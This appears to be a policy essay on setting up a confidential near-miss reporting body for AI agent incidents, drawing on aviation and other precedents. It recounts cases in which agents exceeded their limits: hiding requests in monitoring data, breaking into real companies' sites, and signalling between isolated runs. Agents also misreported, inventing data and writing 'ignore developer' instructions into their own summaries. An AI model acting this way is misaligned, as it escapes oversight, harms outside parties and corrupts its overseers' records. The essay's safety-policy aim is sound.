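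But a neutral host is not enough. NASA also runs the railway scheme that cut derailments at one pilot site, yet only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined it by 2022. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. The largest freight railways promised to join after the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, but then argued with unions about whether they could still discipline workers who repeatedly reported the same kind of mistake. NASA's neutrality could not settle that argument, because the railways decided whom to discipline.

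### Possible hosts

| Host | Trust | Technical skill | Access to secrets | Legal protection | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency (NIST) | Does not regulate, but belongs to a department that may soon do so | Good | Tests unreleased models by agreement | Needs a new law | Secure as an agency, but its AI centre has changed name and priorities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Does not regulate, but needs developers' goodwill | Very good | Tests unreleased models by agreement | Needs a new law, which would not bind American courts | Ministers can reorganise it |
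| Statistical agency | Long record of keeping companies' data secret | Weak on AI | Little so far | Strong, and already in law | High |
| Research contractor | Used to holding rivals' data | Good | Many staff have security clearances | Depends on the agency that pays it | Lasts as long as the contract |
| New non-profit | Has to earn it | Depends on whom it can hire | Whatever developers allow | None of its own | Lasts as long as its funding |

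NIST is the most commonly suggested host. In *Message Incoming*, a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) wanted Congress to set up a voluntary reporting hub there. They argued that NIST works closely with companies but, like NASA with pilots, does not regulate them. They considered CISA but doubted that it had the expertise to deal with harms such as discrimination or AI help with biological weapons. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto added that a statute would make the hub last and let it guarantee confidentiality.

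Both documents cite NIST's experience running the National Vulnerability Database, a catalogue of software flaws, as relevant. That record is mixed, because in early 2024 NIST almost stopped analysing new entries and thousands piled up.

The Federation's proposal also weakens the separation it relies on. The hub's staff could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), while taking steps to minimise retribution. Croxton and colleagues list as one benefit that reporting "earns companies favor with enforcement agencies", but agencies can favour a company only if they know it reported. Pilots had a similar worry in 1975, when reports went to the FAA, which could penalise them. NIST also belongs to the Department of Commerce, where the three bills that appeared in December would put a new AI regulator. Both would then answer to the same cabinet secretary,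 whereas NASA and the FAA have different bosses.

The UK's AI Security Institute has better technical credentials than most possible hosts, because its staff test unreleased models and see how they fail. But in July, agents it was operating in a test exceeded their limits, and it would have to report its own near misses elsewhere. It also depends on developers for access to their models, which gives it a reason not to annoy them.

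The body could sit inside a statistical agency, an arrangement the US government has tried for offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the drilling regulator wanted to learn about near misses that oil companies would not willingly describe to it. It paid the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to collect them through a scheme called SafeOCS (OCS stands for "outer continental shelf"), which opened in 2015. Federal law lets the bureau use the reports only for statistical purposes. The bureau cannot give identifiable reports to the regulator, and they are exempt from public-records requests and protected from use in court. An employee who deliberately leaks one faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

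SafeOCS also receives compulsory reports of certain equipment failures, so the regulator can require a report without reading the identifiable version. GovAI's combination of a reporting duty and a safe harbour would need a similar arrangement.

The same law would be awkward in an emergency. Statistical use means describing groups without identifying anyone in them, so the bureau generally needs the reporter's consent to pass on an identifiable account for any other purpose. Needing consent is tolerable when the report concerns a worn valve, but less so when an AI agent has left a hidden program on a stranger's computer and the stranger needs the details. The bureau also has no particular knowledge of AI and would have to compete with developers to hire experts. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in a November 2025 report that such expertise was concentrated in a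 handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up" (CNAS (2025)).

Research contractors are better placed to hire. The US government funds several non-profit research centres that work only in the public interest, and some already hold companies' secrets. MITRE runs a programme that combines flight data and safety reports from competing airlines. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University takes reports of software flaws, and an archived page from the Department of Homeland Security describes it as a "trusted third party". The contractors' weakness is that their government funding can be insecure. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run the main public list of software flaws would expire the next day. At the last moment, CISA extended the contract for 11 months.

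A new non-profit could involve developers and their staff in its design from the start, an approach that helped ASRS. The nearest existing examples are METR and Redwood Research, but *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic already rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations of this kind. CHIRP, which has taken confidential reports from people in British aviation since 1982, is a more encouraging precedent. A charity now runs it and the aviation regulator pays for it. A charity that takes reports about AI still could not refuse a subpoena unless a law allowed it to.

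The best arrangement probably combines features of several possible hosts. A law like the one that covers statisticians could protect the reports, with an added exception for urgent warnings, and a research contractor could supply the analysts. Setting this up would take longer than creating an office at NIST and would require Congress to act.

### The channel to NIST and the NSA

The US government already has a somewhat similar channel. Under the October 2026 guidance, companies should make any reports the law requires and then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with two offices, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Such reports would be useful to a near-miss body because, as the National Law Review explains, they should concentrate on what the agent did without permission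 and why, and not just on which system it compromised.

The channel sends reports to NIST and the NSA, which lack enforcement powers in the narrow sense that neither can fine a developer or take away a licence. But it is not separate enough from enforcers to reassure a lawyer worried about disclosure. Voluntary guidance cannot prevent an enforcer from asking for a report, and it creates no new penalty for an official who passes one on. The guidance also does not address legal privilege, and the National Law Review advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations, which discourages candid explanations.

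CISA may offer better protection for some of the same information. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, a programme for critical-infrastructure information can protect voluntary reports to the agency from disclosure. The 2002 law behind that programme also limits the use of such reports in civil lawsuits. A developer whose agent nearly broke into a power company might therefore be safer telling CISA than NIST, though the October guidance points it to NIST and the NSA for the explanation.

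The NSA has long experience of guarding secrets, but housing the body there would raise a different concern, because the agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. If an AI agent discovered an unknown software flaw during a near miss, one part of the NSA might want it fixed and another might want to use it. The government has a process for deciding such cases, but it may not lead to the repair the reporting company hoped for.

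The channel is still useful for technical warnings that embarrass nobody, but a developer would be unwise to use it for admissions of fault until a law or a published agreement limits who can receive them.

### How the government emptied a review board

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows how quickly an independent body can stop working. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year to study major cyberattacks. Its 15 or so members came from government and security companies. It could not punish anyone or demand documents, but in 2024 it bluntly blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email.

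In January 2025 the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Within a day of President Trump's return to office, the acting head of the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one, and the investigation stopped. The department could do this with one memo, without showing that the board had done anything wrong, because an executive order had created the board and the department controlled its membership.

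Losing its members would do more damage to a body that holds confidential reports. The board's files stayed with the government, and if a near-miss body's files did too, a new administration could obtain the names of everyone who had reported in confidence under the old one. The founding law should specify what happens to identifiable records if the body closes or loses its leadership, and the safest rule is to destroy them.

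Two bills would create a stronger investigator. Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, from September, would set up a five-member board that could subpoena evidence but would have no regulatory role. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres support, would instead put a board inside CISA. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings.

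Markey's bill also includes a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes its scope as events that could have disrupted critical communications or commerce systems or exposed sensitive information. That scope would suit the Hugging Face breach better than a false tip about a murder. More importantly, the same board would collect near-miss reports and subpoena witnesses, so an engineer might reasonably wonder whether her report could lead to a subpoena. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA collect the reports and leaving subpoenas to the NTSB.

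Senate confirmation and fixed terms make dismissal harder but not impossible. By law, a president may remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's vice chair, before his term ended, and Brown sued. A president has less control over a non-profit or contractor, but the government can still stop paying it.

Funding is therefore as important as appointments. Croxton and colleagues estimate that their hub would cost $10–25 million a year, a rough figure based on what Congress gave two other programmes. If five developers voluntarily funded a $15 million budget in equal shares, any of them could remove a fifth of it by leaving. An annual grant from Congress avoids that dependence but stops during a government shutdown. A compulsory levy on developers would avoid both problems if the body received the money automatically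 and no agency could withhold it.

### One near miss, hour by hour

The following case is invented. One of five large developers is testing an agent's programming skills. At 02:10 on a Tuesday, the agent cannot download a piece of software it needs. The test machine sends performance data to an outside monitoring service, and the agent tries to hide a download request in that data. A filter blocks the message because it is too long. The filter was not meant to catch hidden requests, and a shorter message would have got through.

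An engineer reads the alert at 09:00, pauses similar tests and has the company freeze its records. Under the federal guidance, the company would keep whatever an investigation needs from the model's weights, the test environment, the network logs and the commands that the system refused.

At 09:40 she sends the reporting body a first notice, which takes her ten minutes. The body returns a time-stamped receipt with a random number. The company keeps the receipt in case it needs to claim a penalty waiver.

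Two analysts screen the notice by 10:30, one who has run tests of agents and one who knows network security. They mainly check whether anyone else is in danger now. The monitoring service is a popular product that other developers may also use, so they mark the case urgent and begin work on a warning. If the agent had only tried a wrong password, they might have left the case until the end of the week.

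At 13:00 the analysts phone the engineer. They ask about what isn't in the logs, such as what the team assumed and who was supposed to check it. She explains that her colleagues had tested the filter against web browsing, and that two teams each thought the other was responsible for the monitoring data. The analysts write this down without her colleagues' names and don't record the call.

On Wednesday the company calculates a digital fingerprint of its frozen logs and sends only that to the reporting body. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the logs. If a dispute arises later, the company can produce the logs, and the body can use the fingerprint to confirm that they are unchanged without having had to store them.

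The company sends its fuller report ten days after the event, covering the cause, how long the route was open and the repair. The company has also replayed the agent's recorded steps against the new controls, as the federal guidance suggests, and the controls stopped them. A replay is a better check than running the test again, since an agent may do something different the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May saw this unpredictability as an obstacle to investigations.

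An analyst who did not take part in the call then removes the identifying details. A second analyst tries to guess which company sent the report. If the second analyst guesses correctly and can say why, the first edits the report again.

Finally, the body deletes the engineer's name, her employer's name and the call records, including any backup copies. ASRS can do this soon after the call-back because a pilot's story is usually complete by then. AI investigations can take weeks, as OpenAI's did after the Hugging Face breach, so the body might keep identities until the fuller report is complete, but for no more than 90 days. The names could be subpoenaed during that time if no law prevented it.

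### What makes filing fast

The engineer would have been less willing to write at 09:40 if the form had asked for a root cause. Both Croxton and colleagues and Robusto recommend forms that allow a lot of information but require very little. A first notice could ask only for:

- a contact and a time to call;
- when the event happened and when someone noticed it;
- what the agent was supposed to do;
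- which limit it tried to cross;
- what stopped it;
- whether anyone outside the company was affected;
- whether the same thing could be happening somewhere else.

This resembles the record proposed in Eurasia Review, which would cover the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Any other details can be collected later, during the telephone call.

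CISA's revised form for reporting cyberattacks, from November 2026, shows that a government agency can make reporting simple. Organisations can submit it without signing in, and CISA expects gathering the information and completing the form to take 30 minutes in total, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). Those who sign in can save a draft and track the report. The form also uses a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques so that analysts can match related reports. No equally established vocabulary exists for the reasons an AI agent departs from its task, so a near-miss body would have to develop one from its early reports.

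Reporters also need to be allowed to make mistakes. CISA's *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* tells organisations to send what they know immediately and update it later. A near-miss body should go further and promise that reporters who correct a report will keep their protection unless they lied. Otherwise lawyers will hold the first notice until every sentence is certain. A box beside each answer to mark it "known", "probable" or "guess" would help analysts judge how far to trust early information.

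Duplicate forms also deter reporting. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies had created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlapped. CISA plans to let an organisation list its other reporting duties on one form and to forward the report to the relevant regulators under agreements made in advance. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already takes a single call about an oil spill or railway accident and alerts the right agencies.

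A near-miss form should keep the factual notice for authorities separate from the explanation for the reporting body. Sending everyone the same form would be dangerous, because an enforcer could receive the engineer's admission along with the date and time. Ideally, the developer's own software would separate the two parts before sending anything, so that a mistake at the reporting body could not recombine them.

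Software can also write much of the first draft, taking the time, task, blocked command and filter name directly from the logs. Developers may need this help because they have too many records for people to read. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test.

But an AI system that drafts the report may repeat another system's mistaken or misleading account of its own actions. TechRadar's contributor notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, and recommends treating an agent's account as a claim, not as evidence. The draft should therefore rely on logs that the agent could not change. The federal guidance also advises that people verify the main facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

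Automatic drafts would also make it easier to swamp the analysts with reports of trivial blocks. A person should therefore have to choose which drafts to send, and several attempts by the same route in one test could count as one event.

### Why five developers are hard to disguise

Pilots who report to NASA's ASRS are hard to identify because thousands of people file reports each month, and many of them fly the same kinds of aircraft. But if only five AI developers could have had a particular near miss, a reader with no other information would have a one-in-five chance of guessing the right one.

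One technical detail can make that guess much better. Suppose that a published report mentions an unusual way of connecting agents to their tools. Readers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a report from Developer A would contain this detail, and a 5 per cent chance for a report from any other organisation. If *n* organisations are equally likely to have reported, the chance that it was Developer A is:

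0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05(*n* − 1))

| Possible reporters | Chance it was A, before the detail | Chance it was A, after the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 developers | 20% | 82% |
| 50 developers, deployers and evaluators | 2% | 27% |
| 5,000 pilots, with an equally telling detail | 0.02% | 0.4% |

The detail is equally revealing in each row. What protects the pilot is the size of the crowd.

Readers of AI reports would also be unusually good at guessing where a report came from. Engineers move between developers, rivals study one another's products, and anyone can ask a language model to compare a report with years of public posts. Before publishing, the body should check whether several models and former employees of developers can identify the source from the draft. The engineer is easier to identify than her company, because a colleague who recognises the event may know that only six people were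 on shift. Wei and Heim cite research showing that people still fear being identified even in anonymous systems.

The simplest remedy is to generalise. The invented report might describe an agent that "hid a download request in data sent to a monitoring service". A vaguer version would be that it "tried to misuse a permitted outgoing connection", and an even vaguer one that agents "may look for unexpected ways out". Another developer could turn the first version into a test within an hour. The second gives its engineers a list of things to check, which will take longer. They would learn nothing new from the third. Generalising therefore takes the reporting body little time, but it shifts the delay to everyone who has to work out what the lesson means.

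The second option is to delay publication. A report that appears six months later is harder to connect with a postponed product or a sudden change in a company's tests. Delay works best for lessons about organisation, such as two teams that each relied on the other, because these stay true for years. Delaying a report of an unfixed technical weakness works badly because it leaves every other developer exposed for six months, by which time they may be testing much more capable models.

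A third approach is to withhold a finding until three developers have reported the same failure. Readers could then not single out one developer, although they would know that most of the five had the problem. Statistical agencies use similar rules to avoid publishing figures that reveal a single company's business.

The cost in speed is severe. Suppose that each exposed developer has and reports the failure once every six months on average, at random times. With five such developers, the first report arrives after an average of 6/5 months. Four developers could then supply the second report, and three could supply the third, so the average time to the third report is:

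6/5 + 6/4 + 6/3 = 4.7 months

| Developers exposed and willing to report | First report | Third developer's report | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 months | 4.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 6.5 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 2 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 2 | 3 months | Never | No end |

The rule also requires the same failure to happen at two more companies before anyone warns them, and one of those failures might cause harm.

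A threshold of three developers also conflicts with destroying identities, because once the body has deleted the names, it cannot tell whether three reports came from three developers or from one. It could replace each name with a code, but an ordinary digital fingerprint of the name would not be safe. Anyone who obtained the list could calculate the fingerprints of five candidate names and see which one matched. The body would need to combine each name with a secret key, store the key elsewhere and destroy it at regular intervals. Reports received before a key was destroyed could then no longer be counted together with later ones towards the threshold.

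Different parts of a report call for different remedies. For an urgent hazard, the body could immediately tell developers what to check and leave out who discovered the hazard and how. "Check whether monitoring data can leave your test machines" would reveal less than the full account. The body could publish the explanation later, in general terms or after the third report. It could also widen the pool of possible sources by accepting reports from deployers and evaluators, as the table suggests, if they could plausibly have had the same failure. It could also ask the company whether it minds being named, since developers have sometimes published detailed accounts of their own failures and disguising a well-known event wastes time.

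### Guarding the store

The body would hold a collection of methods for getting past developers' controls, some of which would still work. The reports might also reveal what unreleased models can do, which would interest rivals and foreign governments. An AI agent under test might look for the reports too, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to learn how their test worked.

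Attackers have broken into such collections before. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that someone had broken into its private records of security flaws and had probably used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users. The intruder got in through the account of a person with special access, who had used the same password on another website. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held security assessments of American chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data and said the files were encrypted, but it still had to warn the companies that the hackers might have seen the files.

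The body can best protect sensitive information by holding less of it. In the invented case, it receives a fingerprint of the logs while the logs stay with the developer, which must guard them anyway. This also eases a conflict raised at NIST's workshop. MeriTalk reports that investigators want to preserve prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but these may contain sensitive information. However, the body then has to trust the developer not to lose the logs, because the fingerprint can reveal a change but cannot restore a deleted file.

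The body could keep names, explanations and technical methods in separate systems, so that one stolen password would not open all three. It could store the most dangerous methods on computers with no network connection and require two people to approve access to them. If it used AI to search the reports, it would have to ensure that system had no route to the internet, a precaution that several developers failed to take. It could also delete the exact steps of an attack once the affected companies had fixed the weakness, keeping only a general description.

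Each of these measures makes the analysts' work harder. A pattern may become visible only when somebody reads 40 reports side by side, and a system that prevents a thief from doing this also slows the staff. If old methods are deleted, nobody can re-examine them when a similar failure appears. Most reports describe a wrong assumption or an untested filter, and leaking them would mainly cause embarrassment, so analysts should be able to search them freely. The strictest controls make sense for the few reports that would let a reader repeat the attack.

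## How reports become warnings, statistics and public lessons

Confidential reports help other people only after the body turns them into information suited to each reader. For example, an engineer about to start a test needs to know which connection to close, while a standards agency needs to know whether several companies have left the same connection open.

ASRS has different products for different readers. When a report describes an urgent hazard, its staff send an Alert Bulletin to an organisation that can investigate. If the problem is less urgent, they send a For Your Information notice instead. They tell the recipient that they have not verified the report. Sending it unverified saves time and leaves the checking to people who can inspect the equipment.

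Since 1979, NASA has published CALLBACK, a short monthly bulletin for pilots, controllers and mechanics. It consists mainly of extracts from reports, in the reporters' own words. Some issues stop each story where the pilot had to make a decision, so that readers can work out what they would have done before reading the ending.

Anyone can also search the edited reports in an online database, and NASA compiles sets of 50 reports on common topics such as wake turbulence. Airlines, manufacturers and students can find patterns that NASA's analysts were not looking for.

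### One pattern, four audiences

In several of the failures of 2026, supposedly isolated agents found places to leave one another messages, a pattern that a reporting body could have used. Agents linked to OpenAI used at least ten outside websites in this way, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also passed requests and answers between separate training samples through the company's internal software repository. In October, agents in a test by the research company Trajectory Labs did much the same with a shared cache of software packages, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Those agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the problem is not limited to one developer.

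The table shows how a body might present this pattern to different readers. The wording is invented.

| Audience | Product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and evaluators | Urgent alert | "Agents in separate runs have exchanged messages through shared software stores. List every service that more than one run can write to, and block writing where you can." |
| Deployers | Configuration advice | "If you use several agents, give each its own storage and login. Require a person's approval before an agent uploads a file." |
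| Regulators and standards bodies | Quarterly summary without names | "Several organisations have reported this failure. Isolation checks should cover caches and repositories as well as internet access." |
| The public | Monthly bulletin and database | An engineer's account that stops before the agents find the cache and asks readers what they would have checked |

Deployers need separate advice because they cannot retrain a model and often cannot see how the developer tested it. They mostly control what an agent can access and when a person must approve its actions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of technical guidance, already warns customers that its monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and tells them to keep human approval for consequential actions. A reporting body could add examples from several companies of problems that such monitors missed, which a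 single developer is unlikely to collect.

OpenAI publicly described the misuse of its software repository on 16 September, about five weeks before the agents in Trajectory Labs' test misused their package cache. Nobody had the job of turning that account into a check that others could use and sending it to small evaluators. An alert might not have changed this particular test, because Trajectory Labs wanted to see whether the agents would misbehave. Still, publishing an account does not ensure that the people who need it will realise that it applies to their own system.

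### Fifty mix-ups and a new name

Medicine has a well-documented case in which near-miss reports led to a change. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an antidepressant called Brintellix. Doctors and pharmacists confused it with Brilinta, a drug that prevents blood clots. By June 2015 the agency had received 50 reports of errors involving the two names. None indicated that a patient had taken the wrong drug, but a heart patient who missed Brilinta could have had another heart attack.

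The agency warned doctors and pharmacists in July 2015, but the mix-ups continued. It then worked with the manufacturer, Takeda, to rename the antidepressant, and approved the new name, Trintellix, in May 2016.

The reports worked because they all identified the same removable cause. The warning was less effective because it relied on thousands of busy people being more careful and left the similar names in place. An AI reporting body should likewise prefer recommending that a hazard be removed, for example by closing a connection, to recommending that staff watch their agents more closely. However, the agency that received these reports also regulates drug names. A body without powers would have had to persuade Takeda to change the name without that authority.

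### Coding causes and finding clusters

Analysts have to record reports in the same terms before they can see that two of them describe the same kind of failure. At the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), analysts code what went wrong, who noticed, what the result was and which factors contributed, and they keep the reporter's narrative with the codes. They combine multiple reports of the same event into one record.

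AI has no agreed set of codes for classifying incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, compares the existing sets. Some classify causes. One of these records the system's goal, the technology it used and the technical failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Others classify harm, such as injury or financial loss. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, hosts several of these sets but has not applied any of them to all its entries.

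Codes for harm are of limited use for near misses because they can record only what might have happened. Codes for causes are more useful, but categories based on technology can go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme designed before transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". If the body revises its codes, it also has to recode old reports from their saved narratives, or it will not be able to compare one year with the next.

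The workshop paper describes a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan that suits agents better. It separates system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the tools an agent can use, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. One of Anthropic's break-ins shows how an analyst might use it. Irregular, the evaluation firm that built the test, had given an invented company a name that matched a real domain. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers usually check for such matches. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that in all four runs Claude Opus 4.7 came across evidence that its target was real and carried on, and that in two it reasoned that the real company must still be part of the test.

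The matching name and the open internet connection were contextual factors, and the model's reasoning was a cognitive error. The attack needed all three, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. A better name check would have stopped only this break-in, but closing the connection would also have stopped the other two that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which models uploaded a malicious package to a public software index and scanned about 9,000 systems. An analyst who compares the causes of several cases can put the most useful fix at the top of an alert.

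Comparing reports can also reveal a shared supplier. Irregular ran the test environments behind disclosures by Anthropic and Meta and behind one incident involving OpenAI's models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Irregular's spokesperson said that the Meta incident arose from the same problem as Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Irregular also ran the May test in which Gemini entered the websites of three real companies. It is unclear whether that case had the same cause. A body with reports from all four developers would have seen that they used the same contractor, even if each developer had treated its own case as a single mistake by a contractor.

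De-identification could hide such a cluster. If an analyst replaces "Irregular" with "an outside evaluator" in every report, readers can no longer tell that the reports involve the same evaluator. Analysts should look for shared suppliers, software and test environments before they delete the names, and store any link they find under a code.

### What counts as one event

Sidhu and colleagues list several unsettled questions, including when one incident ends and another begins, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments.

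The Trajectory Labs test shows how much an annual total depends on what counts as one incident. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose website the agents attacked, counts three events in October. On the first day alone, about 40 agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy set up by Epoch. The test could add one, three, 40 or tens of thousands to the total, and each number would be defensible. The body should probably count events but also record the number of runs and agents involved, so that others can count differently.

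The paper also finds no agreement on what reports are for. A report meant to support a full causal analysis needs much more detail than one that only flags a case for investigation. Under the European Commission's template, the first report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definite one, while the OECD's template calls for detailed causes from the start. The Commission's approach is better for near misses because it allows a short first notice.

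The paper finds no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, even among AI products on sale. It discusses monitoring only for systems already in use, whereas most of the failures of 2026 happened in training and tests, where the gap is probably wider.

### What the numbers cannot show

Suppose developers have 200 near misses a year and report 20 per cent of them, so the body receives 40 reports. If better protection raises the share reported to 40 per cent, the body receives 80, although nothing has become more dangerous.

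| Near misses in the year | Share reported | Reports received |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 40 |
| 200 | 40% | 80 |
| 400 | 20% | 80 |
| 400 | 10% | 40 |

The body sees only the figures in the last column, so it cannot tell the second row from the third. In the fourth row, the danger has doubled but the number of reports has not changed. NASA warns users of its database that the number of reports gives only a minimum for the number of events. If pilots report 80 different events of some kind, at least 80 happened.

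A rate can be more informative than a count, but only if its numerator and denominator are defined the same way each time. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 cybersecurity runs, or about one in 23,500, while the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in about one run in 12. The second rate is about 2,000 times the first, but it doesn't show that the institute's agents were that much more dangerous, because the institute ran a single challenge with some safeguards off and counted actions milder than break-ins.

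Some organisations give no total. Irregular did not state in its August account of its failures how many of its tests had ended in an attack on a real system. The Blaze quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who called the account heavy on "marketing spin" and said its language made several break-ins sound like one.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

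Suppose that developers report 40 near misses and deployers report 30, and that 12 events appear on both lists. Developers therefore reported 12 of the 30 events that deployers noticed, or 40 per cent. If they reported the same share of all events, their 40 reports are 40 per cent of the total:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different events (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 that nobody reported. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard calculation gives a range of about 65 to 130 for the total.

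The larger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. AI near misses will often break this assumption, because some are easy for everyone to see and others are visible only to the developer. The next table uses invented numbers that produce the same two lists, but the true total is 200.

| | Visible to a deployer | Visible only to the developer | All events |
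|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Developers' reports | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Deployers' reports | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| On both lists | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Estimate from the lists | 60 | None possible | 100 |

The estimate for the visible events is correct. The deployers' list contains no information about the other 140, so the combined estimate of 100 is half the true total. Collecting more reports of the same kind would not correct this error. The body should therefore estimate each kind of event separately and say when it has no second source.

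Other mistakes push the estimate up. A deployer may not report an event if it knows that the developer already has. If this cuts the overlap from 12 to 6 while the lists stay the same length, the estimate doubles to 200. Analysts may also fail to recognise that two reports describe the same event. If they spot only 8 of the 12 matches, they will estimate 150.

Matching developers' reports to publicly observed activity will be difficult when outsiders cannot identify the agent. *Incident Investigations*, by the research lab Transluce, collects agent activity the lab has found on the public internet. Some entries are marked "Model and operator unknown", so an analyst might have a developer's report of the same activity and not realise it.

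A random sample of test transcripts, like the sample of patients' records in the American hospital study, would provide a better second list, because the choice of transcripts does not depend on what the developer noticed. It would still miss anything the reviewers failed to recognise or the logs did not record. People may notice things that logs do not show. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

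### OpenAI's six reports

Some of the best material for other developers in 2026 came from companies that published accounts of their own failures under their own names. If that became normal, a confidential body would have less to do.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September with six reports, is the clearest attempt to make such reporting normal. OpenAI argued that these examples could help other developers find the same problems when their own systems become as capable, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The table lists the six cases, each with a check it might prompt.

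| What OpenAI's models did | What another developer could check |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model added instructions to ignore its developer to the summaries it used to continue its own work; OpenAI found 27 such summaries | Whether summaries contain instructions that nobody gave |
| Models in training used summaries to hide mistakes and invent missing data | Whether each summary matches the full log |
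| A model found a leaked access key, used it without permission and then made up the figures it could not find | Whether agents can use keys that nobody gave them |
| Models put data and an image on public websites to get a citation or an image search | Whether agents can upload files during research tasks |
| Models passed answers between training samples through a software repository | Which shared services agents can write to |
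| Agents with orders to use only local files shared a workbook through a public website | Whether anything besides the order enforces the limit |

The cases OpenAI published are specific enough to be useful, and most describe events that outsiders would never have discovered. But OpenAI published them late. The earliest event dates from October 2025, and the company had discovered at least two of the cases by 25 May, 114 days before publication. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited to combine several cases.

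Under its framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, even if it has not fully fixed the behaviour. It set no timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases generally involve third parties, so cases with victims can take the longest. Legal and security obligations can also delay publication of the details.

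OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish. Employees can take a case to senior leaders if the safety teams overrule them, according to Fried and Sabin, but nobody outside the company can.

A framework limited to "misalignment" can leave out serious events. Google did not disclose the Gemini intrusions until the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to Bot Mutiny, Google did not consider them misalignment, because the model had mistaken real websites for part of the test and had stopped. That may be a fair description of the model, but another developer could repeat the same failure, and the lesson is much the same whether the model or the test was at fault.

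### Two accounts of one failed evaluation

In November, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI each published an account of the same failure. Trajectory Labs was testing how agents running on Gemini 4 Argon would respond to an impossible task. It told them to find the official answers to problems that do not exist in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and never to give up.

On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website for administrators' passwords and test records. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid reports that Epoch received 487 messages in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

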